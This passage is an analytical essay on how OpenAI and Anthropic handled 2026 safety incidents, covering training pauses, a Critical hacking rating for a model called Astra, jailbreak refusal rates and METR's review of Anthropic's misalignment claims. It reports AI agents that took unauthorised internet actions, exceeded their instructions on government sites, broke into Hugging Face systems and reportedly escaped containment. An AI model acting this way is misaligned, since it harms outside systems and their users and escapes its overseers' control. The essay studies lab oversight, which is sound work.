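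Anthropic responded differently to similar surprises, so incidents alone evidently didn't determine what a lab did. 刘's Chinese news report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions during safety tests in July. In early August the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted, days before OpenAI announced its pause, that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. By September, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, citing a drastic acceleration in AI progress since about the summer as one reason.

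### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI spent about three and a half weeks finding out whether its suspicion about Astra was right. The model scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded.

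OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It also judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with the model's most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. The Critical rating showed that the original warning was correct. A company that waited for that confirmation before tightening security would have lost three and a half weeks.

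In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused an impressive 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may still not stop a persistent attacker. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that Astra would refuse all of them would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41 percent. OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on refusals alone. It has other protections, including filters and bans, that may stop an attack when Astra doesn't refuse.

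OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the usual product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. A test modelled on the last incident can show whether a lab has fixed that particular problem, but it is much weaker evidence about problems nobody has seen yet.

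### A second pause in September

Another incident happened on 20 September, 23 days into the large run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI itself links its next pause to this incident. On 25 September, the company disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

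OpenAI stopped evaluations of its most capable models as well as training, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) adds that one of the incidents before the pause had exposed users' images. Stopping evaluations makes sense when the tests themselves may let a model do harm outside the lab, although the lab needs tests to find out what its models can do.

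OpenAI's promise to halt in the Preparedness Framework depends on how capable a model is, but the September pause followed what models had done. The company had to set its own condition for resuming, and said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It gave no figure for how confident it needed to be, and said it expected to have to pause again. On 23 October, about four weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

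This sequence suggests that a lab may not be able to pause once, fix its security and carry on. The August improvements may have prevented several incidents, but within weeks OpenAI again judged that it needed to stop.

### Doubts from METR and from staff

Anthropic had said publicly that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR examined that claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to how Anthropic had trained the models to behave.

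If a lab judges a model safe mainly because its abilities are limited, a capability jump removes that reason, and the lab can't carry its low risk estimate over to the next model. METR also described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would probably have been too reassured.

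A month later, some of the companies' own staff expressed similar doubts. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profits first.

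Anonymous sources can't establish what share of the staff holds these views, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the concerns come from two dozen people, not one disgruntled colleague, and they involve models that outsiders can't examine. The companies didn't dismiss them. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It had already delayed pretraining a model to improve security.

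### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining by at least six weeks. The company wanted its next models to be better aligned and better protected. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

Anthropic says no incident prompted the decision to delay, and it cited no test result or probability. Its policy didn't require the delay, and Amodei presented it as voluntary.

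Amodei has never liked treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because a developer's choices change the odds. That reasoning fits the decision to delay well. A lab that can lower the chance of theft by waiting six weeks may want to wait even if it can't say whether the chance started at 2 percent or 10 percent. It still needs some idea of how much waiting will help in order to choose between six weeks and six months.

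Lifland calculated that the delay would gain only a few days. He would rather see AI research pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. His argument is about the speed of the whole field, but a delay that barely slows the field can still protect one set of weights if the security team uses the time well.

The timing also made people wonder about Anthropic's motives. The company had gone public on 19 November, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised a record $81 billion. A newly listed company has reasons to avoid an expensive delay, but also to look responsible. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining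 some models and planned to use its computers for later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both could be right, because a real safety pause could also suit the company's schedule.

### Did the plans work?

| Decision | What prompted it | Did a written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Tests could not rule out a crossing | Yes |
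| High rating for ChatGPT Agent | Precaution as models neared the threshold | The rating was a judgement; the safeguards then followed |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Test results on hacking | No |
| OpenAI's August slowdown | An incident, then a test result | Partly, because of the Critical level |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incidents | No specific threshold |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | The company's own judgement | No |

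One argument that the plans worked is that the companies stopped. OpenAI paused training twice while competing with a rival that was growing faster, and 刘 reports that its investors were already disappointed with its revenue. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model in April. The written plans probably helped even where they didn't strictly apply. By August, OpenAI had a definition of Critical, people whose job was to apply it, and a public promise that would have been embarrassing to break. It acted the day after it concluded it couldn't rule out that level.

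On a less favorable reading, the important warnings came too late or from the wrong place. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems before any of its models had reached the level at which it had promised to halt. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when hacking was the main danger. Only the 2025 biology safeguards clearly followed a written threshold before any trouble, and the companies had seen that danger approaching for some time. They would not have that time in a sudden jump.

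The companies were better at stopping than at noticing in advance that they needed to. For some dangers that may be enough. OpenAI could learn from the break-in at Hugging Face because the damage was limited and the company still controlled its models. A pause would not have brought back Astra's weights after a theft, so OpenAI could not have learned from that in the same way. A lab that relies on incidents to decide when to act has to be confident that the first serious one will be survivable.

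The case for advance triggers would be stronger if they had caught at least one of the 2026 surprises before it did harm. The closest example is Astra, where a test triggered extra security before release, and OpenAI confirmed three and a half weeks later that the danger was real. But OpenAI was already tightening its security because of the break-in, so nobody can tell how quickly or thoroughly it would have responded to the test alone.

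Six decisions by two companies are also very few. None ended in a catastrophe, but even if the six cases were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 0 to 46 percent. They aren't independent, because the same people made several of the decisions, often in response to the same events or to each other.

Nearly everything the public knows about these cases comes from the companies, which can choose which incidents to disclose and how to explain a delay. 刘 quotes commenters in China who were suspicious of OpenAI in August and asked whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. Others had the same suspicion about Anthropic in November. From outside, a real safety pause and a failing run would look alike. Labs may also have seen worrying results and taken no action, and they have little reason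 to publish those cases.

Evaluators with the same access as employees could check some of this, including whether computers reserved for pretraining had been used for other work, whether the security team had finished what it promised, and how often an alarming test result led to no action. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and Anthropic has already begun working with some.
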